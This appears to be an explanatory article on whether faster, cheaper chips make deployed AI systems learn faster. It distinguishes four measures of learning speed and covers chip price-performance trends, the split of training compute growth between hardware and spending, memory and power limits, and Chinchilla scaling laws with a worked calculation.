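# Growth in computing power and the learning speed of deployed AI systems

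## What "learning speed" means for an AI system already in use

Computer chips have become faster and cheaper for about sixty years. Since about 2012, AI developers have also used far more calculation to build each new generation of models, and the models have become far more capable. Researchers call this calculation *compute* and count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each an addition or multiplication of two numbers. Many people expect the AI systems they already use, such as a chat assistant or a program that writes code, to learn at a pace that matches the growth in computing power. This expectation rests on three claims: better chips give developers more compute, more compute yields more capable models, and more capable models learn faster once people use them.

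"Learning speed" in the last of these claims can refer to at least four quantities, and computing power affects some much more than others. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of what happens to a model between training and retirement.

### Training, freezing, deployment, replacement

Most leading models are neural networks: mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable numbers inside them, the *weights*. Training sets the weights. The developer's software feeds the network a piece of data, measures the error in its output, and moves every weight a little in the direction that would have made the error smaller. One such step looks like this:

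w_new = w_old − η · ∇E(w_old)

Here w is all the weights, E is the error, ∇E is the direction in which the error rises fastest, and η is the step size. A training run repeats this step many times with more data.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes two main stages of training. The first and larger is *pretraining*, in which a language model learns to predict the next piece of text. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then fits the model to its purpose, using less compute and a good deal of human labour. It includes *reinforcement learning* (RL), which adjusts the model according to the reward each of its attempts receives. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

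At some point the developer stops, saves the weights as a *checkpoint*, tests it and releases it. After that the weights normally stay as they are. Running the finished model is called *inference*, and it amounts to evaluating a fixed function:

answer = f(w, c)

The second input, c, is the context, which includes the user's question, the conversation so far, and any documents or instructions that come with it. A conversation changes only c, not the weights w that were set during training. Transformer's news feature *Teaching AI to learn* gives the example of a user telling a model that it did a good job, which has no effect on the weights. An assistant that seems to remember its user has notes about that person in a separate database, and the software copies them into c when they are relevant.

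Developers freeze a model's weights for several reasons. Changing the weights to teach a model something new tends to destroy old abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A model that updated after every chat would also be open to sabotage, since hostile users could teach it racism. Updates also undermine certification. A released checkpoint accumulates benchmark reports, integration tests, reviews by testers who attack the model to find its faults, and sometimes an external sign-off, all of which refer to one exact set of weights. *In-Cell Learning* (2026), which proposes a way for a model to learn without changing the released file, argues that losing this certification limits learning in deployment more than chip time does. That ranking favors the paper's own proposal, and many researchers would probably put forgetting first. The computer scientist Yejin Choi, quoted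 in Transformer, has also warned that earlier safety tests may no longer hold for a model that keeps learning after release.

Eventually the developer replaces the checkpoint. It seems that developers can do this by continuing from the existing weights and mixing in some older data to limit forgetting, as a reader commented below a Transformer article that described replacement as retraining on everything the model had already learned plus the new material. Bengio and colleagues describe continual fine-tuning, further rounds of training after release, as a way to keep large models current without repeating pretraining. The product may keep its name when the weights change. A user who finds an assistant better in the autumn than in the spring may well be using different weights, in which case the improvement reflects the developer's training runs and is very little evidence of what the assistant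 learned in use.

### Four measures

*Sample efficiency* is how much a system learns from each example or attempt. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, used the term in this sense in a reply to Dwarkesh Patel's essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). In a later essay there laying out the case for continued scaling, Patel puts models at about one millionth of human sample efficiency during training. The figure is a loose order of magnitude, but few people in the field dispute that models learn less from each example than humans do.

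The second measure is the time that training takes to reach a fixed score. If a run needs C operations, and the developer has n chips that each perform r operations per second and stay busy for a fraction u of the time, then

training time = C / (n · r · u)

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimates that training AlexNet, an early neural network for recognising images, took roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The training ran for five and a half days on two graphics chips, each rated at 1.58 × 10¹² operations per second and busy for about a third of the time.

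A third meaning is capability gained per calendar year across releases, which is what most charts of AI progress show. One common yardstick is the *time horizon*, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably do some coding tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. The two figures come from models with different weights, so no single model improved by that amount.

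Finally, learning speed can mean how quickly a deployed system adapts to a new user or masters an unfamiliar task. When Patel drafts an essay with a language model passage by passage, its first suggestions are bad. After he rewrites a whole paragraph himself and shows it to the model, its suggestions for the next paragraph are good, but this improvement is lost by the end of the session. His benchmark is a human video editor who, after six months, knows a channel and its audience without anyone having designed a training course for the purpose.

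Patel's essay also shows how widely the measures can differ for a single system. The language model needed an enormous quantity of text in training to learn to write, but it picked up a preference in context from one rewritten paragraph. It adapted within minutes during a session, but would not adapt at all over six months without an external store of notes.

AlexNet's training run went through a set of 1.2 million images 90 times, so the network processed 108 million images, counting repeats. Chips ten times as fast, if kept equally busy, would cut the run from 132 hours to about 13, but the network would still need to process the same number of images.

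| Measure | Typical unit | Direct effect of chips ten times as fast, with data and method unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Sample efficiency | Score gained per example | None |
| Time to a fixed score | Hours | A tenth of the hours |
| Capability per calendar year | Change in score or time horizon per year | None by itself; a gain if the developer uses the chips for larger runs or more experiments |
| Adaptation after deployment | Corrections or sessions needed | Quicker replies, the same number of corrections |

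The right-hand column leaves out indirect effects, which may be large. A developer with ten times the compute will train a bigger model rather than the same model in a tenth of the time. The bigger model may need fewer corrections, but that has to be tested.

### How a system in use improves

Users do see deployed systems improve. A *system* is the product that developers build around one or more models. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that adds a chat interface, web access and filters. A system can improve through changes to the model's weights, to its context, or to the software that controls what goes into the context and how often the model runs.

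The most familiar way for a deployed AI system to improve is through a new model version, which the developer can release at whatever interval it chooses. That interval could become very short. One of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, commented on Patel's essay and described a future in which companies add a round of fine-tuning every week and eventually every day, with a growing share of the data coming from work on the job. At that point, it becomes hard to distinguish replacing a model from letting it learn.

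A better *harness* can raise performance without changing the model's weights. The harness is the software around a model that manages its tools, notes and context; Bengio and colleagues call it scaffolding. Claude Code, a programming tool made by the AI company Anthropic, compresses long sessions into summaries so that work can continue. Patel found that it would often undo an improvement he had worked hard for because the summary left out the reason for it. A harness that kept better notes would fix this particular problem.

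A third route is longer thinking, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers and the developer allows it more compute per question. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground and stays dry until it is drowned. Without intermediate steps, the model answers that it is a sugar cube. With them, it considers pencils, coffee beans and candles, and the beans fit best. More computing power helps directly here, while the model is in use, but the gain doesn't carry over to the next question because the weights stay the same.

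The fourth route is information in context. In *in-context learning*, a model adapts to the text in its *context window*, the text it can take into account at once, without changing its weights. OpenAI's GPT-3 first demonstrated this in 2020, according to Transformer, and several companies have since offered windows of one to two million tokens (short pieces of text). Two million tokens is about 25 novels. Systems can also search an external database and add what they find to the context. *Learning on the Job* (2026) applies the idea to agents with frozen weights by storing lessons from deployment feedback outside the model.

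The fifth route is to change the deployed model's weights without waiting for the developer's next version. In its ambitious form, *continual learning*, a model's weights are updated from experience after deployment without losing earlier abilities. More modest versions are already on sale. For example, Google lets business customers adjust its Gemini models through low-rank adaptation, which adds a small set of trainable weights, about as large as a short phone video, to a frozen base. Anything beyond that is experimental. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) covers a November 2026 preprint by Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues, in which a model with 27 billion weights edited some of them itself. The best edit raised its accuracy on unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Every session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate, and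 The Rio Times found no independent replication.

### Where the hardware view came from, and who disputes it

Moore's law describes how many components fit on a chip at the lowest cost per component. Gordon Moore made no claim about learning, and it was others who connected his forecast to intelligence. In *Cramming more components onto integrated circuits*, Moore (1965) forecast that by 1975 economics might favour 65,000 components on a single chip. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he had drawn a line through five data points from 1959 to 1964 and read off a doubling every twelve months. In 1975 he slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years.

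The inventor Ray Kurzweil took several of those steps at once. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) plotted the calculating speed that $1,000 would buy across 49 twentieth-century machines and found that the growth rate was itself increasing. He estimated the brain's capacity at 10¹¹ neurons × 10³ connections × 200 calculations per second, or 2 × 10¹⁶ per second, and expected $1,000 to buy that much by about 2023. People who cite him for the hardware view tend to omit his caveat that such capacity is a "necessary but not sufficient condition" and that software is also needed. His main point about learning speed was that machines can copy what another machine has learned. His team spent years training one computer to recognise speech, and any other computer could then download the result in seconds. A frozen model has this advantage over people in full.

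OpenAI's 2018 analysis shifted attention from chips to training runs. It found that the compute used in the largest runs had doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, growing more than 300,000-fold. Doubling every two years would have produced a sevenfold increase. OpenAI attributed the growth mainly to researchers using, and paying for, more chips in parallel, and listed new algorithms and data alongside compute as drivers of progress. Within weeks, Carey (2018) argued in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that such growth would soon become unaffordable. A later tally, *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, found less than one doubling from 2018 to 2021, compared with about ten if the trend had continued.

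The best-known statement of the case for computation is Sutton's two-page essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Drawing on 70 years of AI research, with examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, Sutton argued that general methods that exploit computation beat methods that build in human knowledge. He gave the falling cost of computation as the ultimate reason, and named search and learning as the two main general methods. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is now also among the sharpest critics of models that stop learning, though some read his essay as a promise that scale will take care of everything. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he and his former student Khurram Javed present Oak Lab, a company they founded to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. The two positions are compatible, because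 a model frozen at release no longer uses learning, one of his two methods.

Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI argues most plainly that scale will suffice, saying that continued scaling will produce something indistinguishable from human learning "for free". Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, said in August 2025 that continual learning may be less difficult than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Neither statement implies that more hardware will solve the problem, though people often group the two with Lambert.

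On the other side, Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" in June 2025 and gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. The *AI 2027* forecaster who replied to him gave the same odds for the end of 2028. Patel has since written on the Dwarkesh Podcast that companies will soon release something they call continual learning, but that the human-level version is another five to ten years away. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with him about the gap between AI and human learning in a Dwarkesh Podcast interview whose title describes a move from an age of scaling to an "age of research". Andrej Karpathy, another founding member of OpenAI, expects a major change in the algorithms. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, thinks the recent proposals mostly make models forget a little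 less.

Greenblatt is somewhere between the camps. In his reply to Patel, he argued that developers could use reinforcement learning to update a model from outside feedback and from its own checks on its work, in a way that resembles how people learn on the job. He thinks this would work worse than human learning for now, because models are less sample-efficient and less reliable at judging whether their own work went well. He regards both as differences of degree and says models are improving on both.

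## How fast computing power grows, and how much of that is better chips

In late 2026, developers of the largest language models were using about 10,000 times as much compute per training run as in 2020. Over the same years, the amount of computation a dollar buys in AI chips rose perhaps five- to tenfold. Most of the gap comes from developers spending more. The 10,000 figure comes from *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research institute Epoch AI updated in November 2026. The five- to tenfold range applies the institute's estimates of yearly chip progress, 35% and 49%, to the same period.

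### Five growth rates

"Computing power" can mean the power of one chip, of a dollar's worth of chips, or of all the chips the industry owns. Transistor density is the number of transistors, the switches that make up a chip, that fit on a given area. More transistors usually make a chip faster. A chip's speed is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it performs per second, and its *price-performance* is that speed divided by its price. The combined speed of all AI chips sold in a quarter measures how much capacity the world has gained, and compute per training run is the number of calculations used to train one model.

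| Quantity | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip, on Moore's 1975 forecast | 1.4× | Forecast from 1975 |
| Speed of one AI chip | 1.35× | 2010–2023 |
| Price-performance of the AI chips sold | 1.49× | 2023–2025 |
| Total speed of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | Since 2024 |
| Compute in the largest language-model training runs | 5× | Since 2020 |

The figure for single chips comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), which covers 47 chips that researchers have used for AI. The rows below it are from the dashboard. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4× to 6× for annual growth in training compute. That is a doubling about every five months, somewhat slower than the 3.4 months OpenAI measured for 2012 to 2018.

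Moore's law describes only the top row, and Moore framed it in terms of the cost of components as well as their number. A 2023 article in the magazine Asterisk found that the number of transistors per chip had kept up with his forecast, but the cost of each transistor stopped falling in 2011, and for the newest chips it had risen back to its level around 2005. So by Moore's own criterion, the law stalled more than a decade ago.

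AI chips have kept getting cheaper per calculation, largely because designers get more calculation out of each transistor. Most computing has long used 32-bit numbers, but neural networks can work with 16 or even 8 bits, and a chip can fit more of these shorter calculations into the same area. Designers also added circuits that only multiply matrices, which is most of the work in a neural network. Epoch AI found that the average AI chip runs about 8 times as fast in a 16-bit format as with ordinary 32-bit numbers, and about 13 times as fast in an 8-bit format. It equates such gains with three to nine years of normal progress in chip speed. These gains are hard to repeat because numbers can be shortened only so far, and developers often train with longer numbers than they use for inference to keep the model accurate.

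### What a dollar buys

The 49% figure for price-performance is the one that best answers the question of how fast chips improve for someone paying for them. Epoch AI built it from the quarterly sales of 24 kinds of AI chip. For each quarter it divided the combined speed of the chips sold by their combined price:

performance per dollar = Σ (speed of chip i × units sold) / Σ (price of chip i × units sold)

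Chips that sell in large numbers therefore count for more. In the first quarter of 2023, buyers spent about $3.8 billion (in 2025 dollars) on the chips in the data and got 0.92 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's H100 at its 2025 price. In the last quarter of 2025, they spent about $60 billion and got 2.3 times the H100's 2025 figure. A line fitted through all twelve quarters shows performance per dollar growing by 49% a year (90% interval: 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. The first and last quarters alone give growth of about 40% a year.

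Twelve quarters is a short period, and the rise was uneven. From 2023 to mid-2024, while Nvidia's H100 dominated sales, price-performance grew at only 6% a year. Then buyers moved to Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, and price-performance roughly doubled within a year. The next jump may come from Blackwell's successor, Rubin. Epoch AI noted that Nvidia had only recently started to ship Rubin and had not yet recorded any sales of it for the quarter ending in July 2026. An extrapolation from only one or two years is likely to be based on either a plateau or a jump.

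Older data show slower progress. In a study of 470 graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021, Epoch AI found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, or grew about 33% a year. That is well short of "Huang's law", Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's claim that graphics chips improve 25-fold every five years. The two studies measure slightly different things, since the older one looked at chips by release date and the newer one weights them by sales. But a comparison of individual products supports the faster rate. Nvidia's GB300 delivers about 200 times the performance of the company's P100 from 2016 at about 5.5 times the P100's price. That is a 37-fold gain in performance per dollar over nine years, or 49% a year.

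The 49% covers the chip alone, without the server, the network that connects thousands of chips, the electricity or the building. It also uses the speed on the manufacturer's specification sheet, but AI training reaches only 20% to 70% of that speed in practice, according to Epoch AI's hardware study. The prices are even rougher. Epoch AI assigns most chips one representative price, though large customers negotiate their own. Google and Amazon designed their chips mainly for their own data centres and rental customers, so Epoch AI counts what they pay their manufacturing partners. This makes their chips look cheap beside Nvidia's, whose price includes a large profit margin. A change in Nvidia's margin would change the average even if the technology stayed the same.

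Epoch AI measures a chip's speed by multiplying its operations per second by the number of bits in each operand, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long gets the same score. The trend therefore leaves out any speed developers gain by switching to shorter numbers. Counts of training compute usually include that gain, because they count every FLOP equally, whatever the length of the numbers. Chips may therefore account for somewhat more of the growth in training runs than the next calculation suggests.

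### How much of the growth in training runs comes from chips

A developer can put more compute into a run by paying more or by getting more for its money. The two multiply:

growth in compute = growth in cost × growth in price-performance

Training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's dashboard. Multiplying that by the 1.49-fold yearly growth in price-performance gives about 5.2, close to the measured fivefold growth in compute. When factors multiply, their logarithms add, so each factor's share of the growth is its logarithm divided by the total. The logarithm of 1.49 is 0.173 and that of 5.2 is 0.717, so better chips account for about 24% of the growth and higher spending for the other 76%. With the same growth in costs, the ends of the interval for price-performance would put the chips' share between about 20% and 29%.

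By the same numbers, a developer that kept its training budget constant would get 1.49 times as much compute each year as the year before, and would need four years for the fivefold increase that now takes one.

This split is a rough estimate. The price-performance series starts in 2023 and the compute series in 2020, so the calculation assumes chips improved at the same rate before 2023 as after. If they improved at 35% a year, the rate Epoch AI used in a separate analysis of training time, their share of the growth falls to about a fifth. The dashboard gives the 3.5-fold rise in cost without a period or an error range. Spending also includes more than buying additional hardware. A company that runs the same chips for six months instead of three pays twice as much for the run, in rent or in wear, and gets twice the compute without adding chips.

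Epoch AI separated out the effect of longer runs using records of individual models since 2018. It found that each year developers used chips that were 1.41 times as fast, put 1.69 times as many into a run and ran them 1.53 times as long. On a log scale, faster chips account for roughly a quarter of the growth, more chips for two fifths and longer runs for a third. The share for faster chips again slightly overstates technical progress, because faster chips are often more expensive, as with the GB300. The three factors multiply to 3.6, less than the 4.2-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI measured directly over the same period. Epoch AI attributes the difference to gaps in the records, since not every developer publishes all three numbers.

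These rates come from a line fitted to the largest models of each period (the ten largest in the main analysis). This may be why they show steady growth between 2018 and 2021, when the tally mentioned earlier found almost none.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, reaches a similar result by multiplying two growth rates. Computing power per dollar of hardware has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, and investment has grown about 2.5-fold a year. The product is a little under 4-fold a year, close to the paper's figure for the growth of the largest training runs over the past decade, and better chips account for a little under a third of the growth. The three estimates use overlapping data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent studies would be, but in all three, better chips account for well under half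 of the growth. According to Epoch AI, most of the growth in training compute since 2010 has come from higher spending.

### Memory

A chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can multiply them and store the results afterwards. If the memory can't keep up, part of the chip sits idle, and extra calculation speed helps less than the chip's specifications suggest. Memory performance depends on capacity, the amount of data the memory holds, and bandwidth, the amount it can pass to the processor each second. Epoch AI's 2023 study found that both doubled only about every four years on AI chips, while calculation speed doubled every 2.3 years. Over ten years, these rates make a chip about 20 times as fast but give its memory less than 6 times the capacity and bandwidth, a gap engineers call the memory wall.

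In 2023 the wall looked as if it might stop the growth of training compute. The Asterisk article estimated that a six-month run that kept its chips busy 60% of the time spent about two and a half months moving data. It calculated that training compute could grow at most threefold by 2030 if developers let that time no more than double. Training compute has since kept growing fivefold a year, a rate at which it passed that limit in about eight months.

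The calculation seems to have gone wrong because it relied on the slow improvement of ordinary memory. Developers bought many more chips, each with its own memory, and chipmakers switched to high-bandwidth memory, which stacks several layers of memory chips and connects them to the processor through many parallel links. Epoch AI estimates that the total memory bandwidth of the AI chips shipped has grown between 4.0- and 4.5-fold a year. This growth mostly reflects the number of chips sold, so it is weak evidence of whether each chip's memory is catching up.

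A newer and more informative measure is the index of inference capacity on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, which counts memory and the links between chips as well as calculation speed. By that index, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, against 2.6-fold for calculation alone. This suggests that recent chips have improved faster in memory and connections than in arithmetic, at least for agents, which depend heavily on both. Memory matters most while a model is in use, because it limits how much text a system can hold for each user. The index covers only one year, though, and doesn't replace the long record of slower improvement.

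### What could slow the growth

Training runs cannot outgrow the world's supply of chips for long. Compute per run grows fivefold a year, while the capacity of the chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. The largest run's share of new supply therefore doubles each year. There is still some slack, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page. If they took over all the rest, they would gain a one-time factor of three to five, or about a year of growth at the present rate. They would also have to outbid the companies that use those chips now, and split their own chips between training and serving customers, whose demand is growing much faster than supply.

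Large sites also leave some room for training runs to grow. The biggest run in a 2026 summary by Epoch AI is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips, each of which can do nearly 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers. If the whole site trained one model at 40% of its rated speed, it could repeat Grok 4's training in about ten days. A nine-month run would use some 28 times as much compute as Grok 4's did, an increase that would take about two years on the current trend.

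Nine months is probably close to the longest run that makes sense. Epoch AI found that runs have lengthened by about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that this has to end because a developer that starts a run commits itself to the methods and chips of that day. Suppose the model has to be ready on a fixed date, and that progress in algorithms and chips multiplies the value of each day of computing by e^g every year. Then a run that lasts T years, and so starts T years before the date, achieves

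effective compute ∝ T · e^(−g·T)

For a given finish date, a longer training run adds computing days but has to start earlier, with worse algorithms and chips. The best length is T = 1/g, where g is the combined continuous growth rate of the two. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, which makes g = ln(3 × 1.35) ≈ 1.4 and T about 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, with an uncertainty range of 6 to 14 months. On current trends, the largest runs will reach that length around May 2027, give or take two years. Growth in training compute would then drop from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year, unless developers added chips faster.

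More chips cost more money. At 3.5-fold growth a year, a training run that costs $300 million today would cost about $13 billion in three years. A few companies have increased their spending at a similar rate. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI. But the companies that build most of the data centres are growing more slowly. *AI Has a Memory Problem*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites projections that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet will spend about $650 billion on AI data centres in 2026, triple the $217 billion they spent in 2024. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page projected that capital spending by these four companies and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Companies can spend beyond that point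 by borrowing or drawing on savings, as long as lenders and shareholders believe the money will come back.

The electricity supply for AI has to grow almost as fast as computing power. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI tripled the power capacity of its data centres in both 2024 and 2025 while its computing power grew about fourfold a year, so more efficient hardware added only about a third a year. AI computing worldwide already draws tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York state. Epoch AI also found that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A site that needs a gigawatt takes about two years to build, so developers are deciding now how much capacity they will have in late 2028. A cut in spending today would affect training runs only after the sites already under construction had opened.

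Memory is scarce too. Epoch AI reported that AI chips took more than 90% of the world's output of high-bandwidth memory in 2025, and that the memory's price jumped in early 2026. Epoch AI's Venkat Somala estimates that this memory now makes up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024. Manufacturers are struggling to expand output fast enough, according to CSIS. As long as memory stays expensive, a cheaper processor does little to lower the cost of the whole chip.

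Physical limits on transistors are further off. The Asterisk article expected that by about 2030, heat would make smaller transistors unreliable because random molecular motion could flip them, and that the light used to print circuits would reach its limit around 2029. Manufacturers can partly work around both limits, for example by stacking transistors in layers or building chips for a single kind of calculation. These limits also affect only chip improvement, the smaller factor in the growth of training compute. If chips stopped improving but spending kept growing at the same pace, training compute would still rise 3.5-fold a year, compared with about 1.5-fold if only chips improved.

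## What more computing power buys in pretraining

In pretraining, researchers can measure the benefit of extra compute quite precisely, because the model has only one task, predicting the next token. They score it by its *loss*. The loss on each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and the overall loss is the average over a large body of text. A lower loss is better. A loss of 1.9 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 15%.

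### The formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens and fitted a formula to their final losses:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of tokens in its training text. The fit determines the constants A, B, α and β, which are all positive. The term with N is the penalty for limited model size, and the term with D is the penalty for limited training text. E is the *irreducible loss*, which even a perfect model would have because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. More compute can lower only the other two terms, which together make up the reducible loss.

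Compute depends on the same two quantities:

C ≈ 6 · N · D

The 6 is the number of operations per weight per token. For each weight, predicting a token takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to change the weight takes about four more. With a fixed amount of computation, a developer that wants a larger model therefore has to train it on less text.

### How the advice changed

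The earlier paper *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) had found that loss falls smoothly as models, data and compute grow. Doubling the number of weights lowered the loss by only about 5%. But the trend held over so many orders of magnitude that, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out, developers could use cheap small models to predict how an expensive large one would perform. According to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code from models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

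Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to use most of any extra compute to make models larger, with the number of weights N growing as C^0.73 and the number of training tokens D as C^0.27. Developers largely did so. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per weight. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that N and D should grow equally, each as C^0.5, with about 20 tokens per weight. They tested this by training Chinchilla with about as much compute as Gopher, an earlier model from their company, but with a quarter of the weights and more than four times the text. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against 60.0% for Gopher. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that this correction gave the same improvement as 1.75 to 4 times as much compute.

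The formula, often called the Chinchilla law, has also needed corrections. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a figure in *Chinchilla Scaling* and found that the published constants fitted them badly. The fitting software had stopped too early, and rounding in the printed paper made the fit worse. The published formula implied about 70 tokens per weight, but the new fit gave about 20, which agrees with Hoffmann and colleagues' two other methods.

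Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced most of the disagreement with the 2020 study by Kaplan and colleagues to how it counted weights. The 2020 study left out the embedding weights, which turn tokens into lists of numbers. These weights make up a large share of a small model, and many of the study's models were small. When Pearce and Song trained five tiny models, they got an exponent for N of 0.49 when they counted all the weights and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

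The ratio of 20 held up in one check but looks less certain in another. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the original paper's weight counts differed by as much as 15% from a standard calculation, but that this hardly changed the ratio. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, questioned the formula itself, because it adds the two penalties as if the effects of model size and amount of text were independent. They raised the sum of the penalties to a fitted power so that the two could interact. This cut the error in predicting much larger runs from 5.2% to 0.7% on their own training runs, but made almost no difference on a second set. At the compute of today's leading models, the two formulas recommend ratios that differ by up to 100-fold, so the ratio of 20 isn't settled at that scale.

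Many developers depart from the ratio on purpose. According to *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025), Meta trained the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, whereas the Chinchilla law gives about 200 billion. This wastes training compute by the law's standard, but it produces a small model that is cheap to run for millions of users.

### A worked example

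With the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, the formula is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

If a model with N weights is trained on D = 20N tokens, training takes C = 120N² FLOP, so N = √(C/120). A run of 10²⁵ FLOP therefore gives a model with 289 billion weights trained on 5.8 trillion tokens. Its size penalty of 0.050 and text penalty of 0.045 add up to a reducible loss of 0.095. The table repeats the calculation for three fivefold increases in computing power, which would take three years at the recent pace.

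| Training compute (FLOP) | Weights | Tokens | Reducible loss | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 289 billion | 5.8 trillion | 0.095 | |
| 5 × 10²⁵ | 645 billion | 12.9 trillion | 0.071 | 0.024 |
| 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 1.4 trillion | 28.9 trillion | 0.053 | 0.018 |
| 1.25 × 10²⁷ | 3.2 trillion | 64.5 trillion | 0.040 | 0.013 |

Each fivefold increase removes about a quarter of the remaining reducible loss, so steady exponential growth in compute brings a smaller gain every year. The first increase lowers the total loss by 1.2%, from 1.912 to 1.888. With the rounded constants that Hoffmann and colleagues printed, the reducible loss would fall by about a fifth, from 0.161 to 0.127.

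Better chips alone, which provide 1.49 times as much compute per dollar each year, would cut the reducible loss by about 7% a year (6% with the printed constants). Pearce and Song give the general rule that reducible loss is proportional to C^−0.178, where C is compute, so halving it takes about 49 times the compute. Developers reach that in about two and a half years when their compute grows fivefold a year, but would need almost ten years with a fixed budget and better chips.

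These figures are extrapolations, because the models used for the fit had at most about 16 billion weights and the model in the first row of the table already has 18 times as many. The estimate of E also has a standard error of 0.03, about a third of the reducible loss in that row. The shrinking gains are more certain than any individual figure.

### From loss to abilities

A 1.2% fall in loss may or may not be trivial. The average covers every token, including the many that are easy or random, so it can hide a large improvement on the few tokens that decide whether a proof or program is right. Chinchilla, which used about the same compute as Gopher, did better on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects but worse on four, including college mathematics and formal logic.

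For small models, loss is a fairly good guide to test scores. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) plotted models' average accuracy on five language tests against loss, and the results fell on a single curve, whatever mix of text the models had trained on. On harder tests in mathematics and programming, the same models scored barely above chance, so the researchers had to measure how much probability the models gave to the correct answers. That probability rose as loss fell, but a user would have seen no improvement because the answers were still wrong.

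Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether exponential growth in compute produces steady or exponential growth in abilities. A model's quality also depends on more than pretraining compute. OpenAI apparently used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, and Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after pretraining, although more pretraining compute still helps.

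More compute does improve one kind of learning speed in pretraining, sample efficiency. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models reach the same loss on less text. By the formula above, the model with 645 billion weights would match the loss of the one with 289 billion after 3.0 trillion tokens instead of 5.8 trillion, using about 16% more compute. But even an infinitely large model would need some 750 billion tokens to reach that loss, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime. The formula covers only pretraining, so it can't be used to estimate how quickly the finished model picks up a user's preferences.

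### Whether text is running out

More compute helps much less if the supply of text stays fixed. Suppose the developer in the example can't find more than 5.8 trillion tokens and puts every increase in compute into a larger model. After one fivefold increase, the limit hardly matters: the reducible loss would be 0.073, compared with 0.071 if the text had grown too. After three, it would be 0.054 instead of 0.040, and no model, however large, could get below 0.045, the loss due to limited text alone. The true gap is probably larger, because Videau and colleagues found that extra weights help more when the text grows too. If compute grows fivefold every year, keeping 20 tokens per weight requires about 2.2 times as much text each year.

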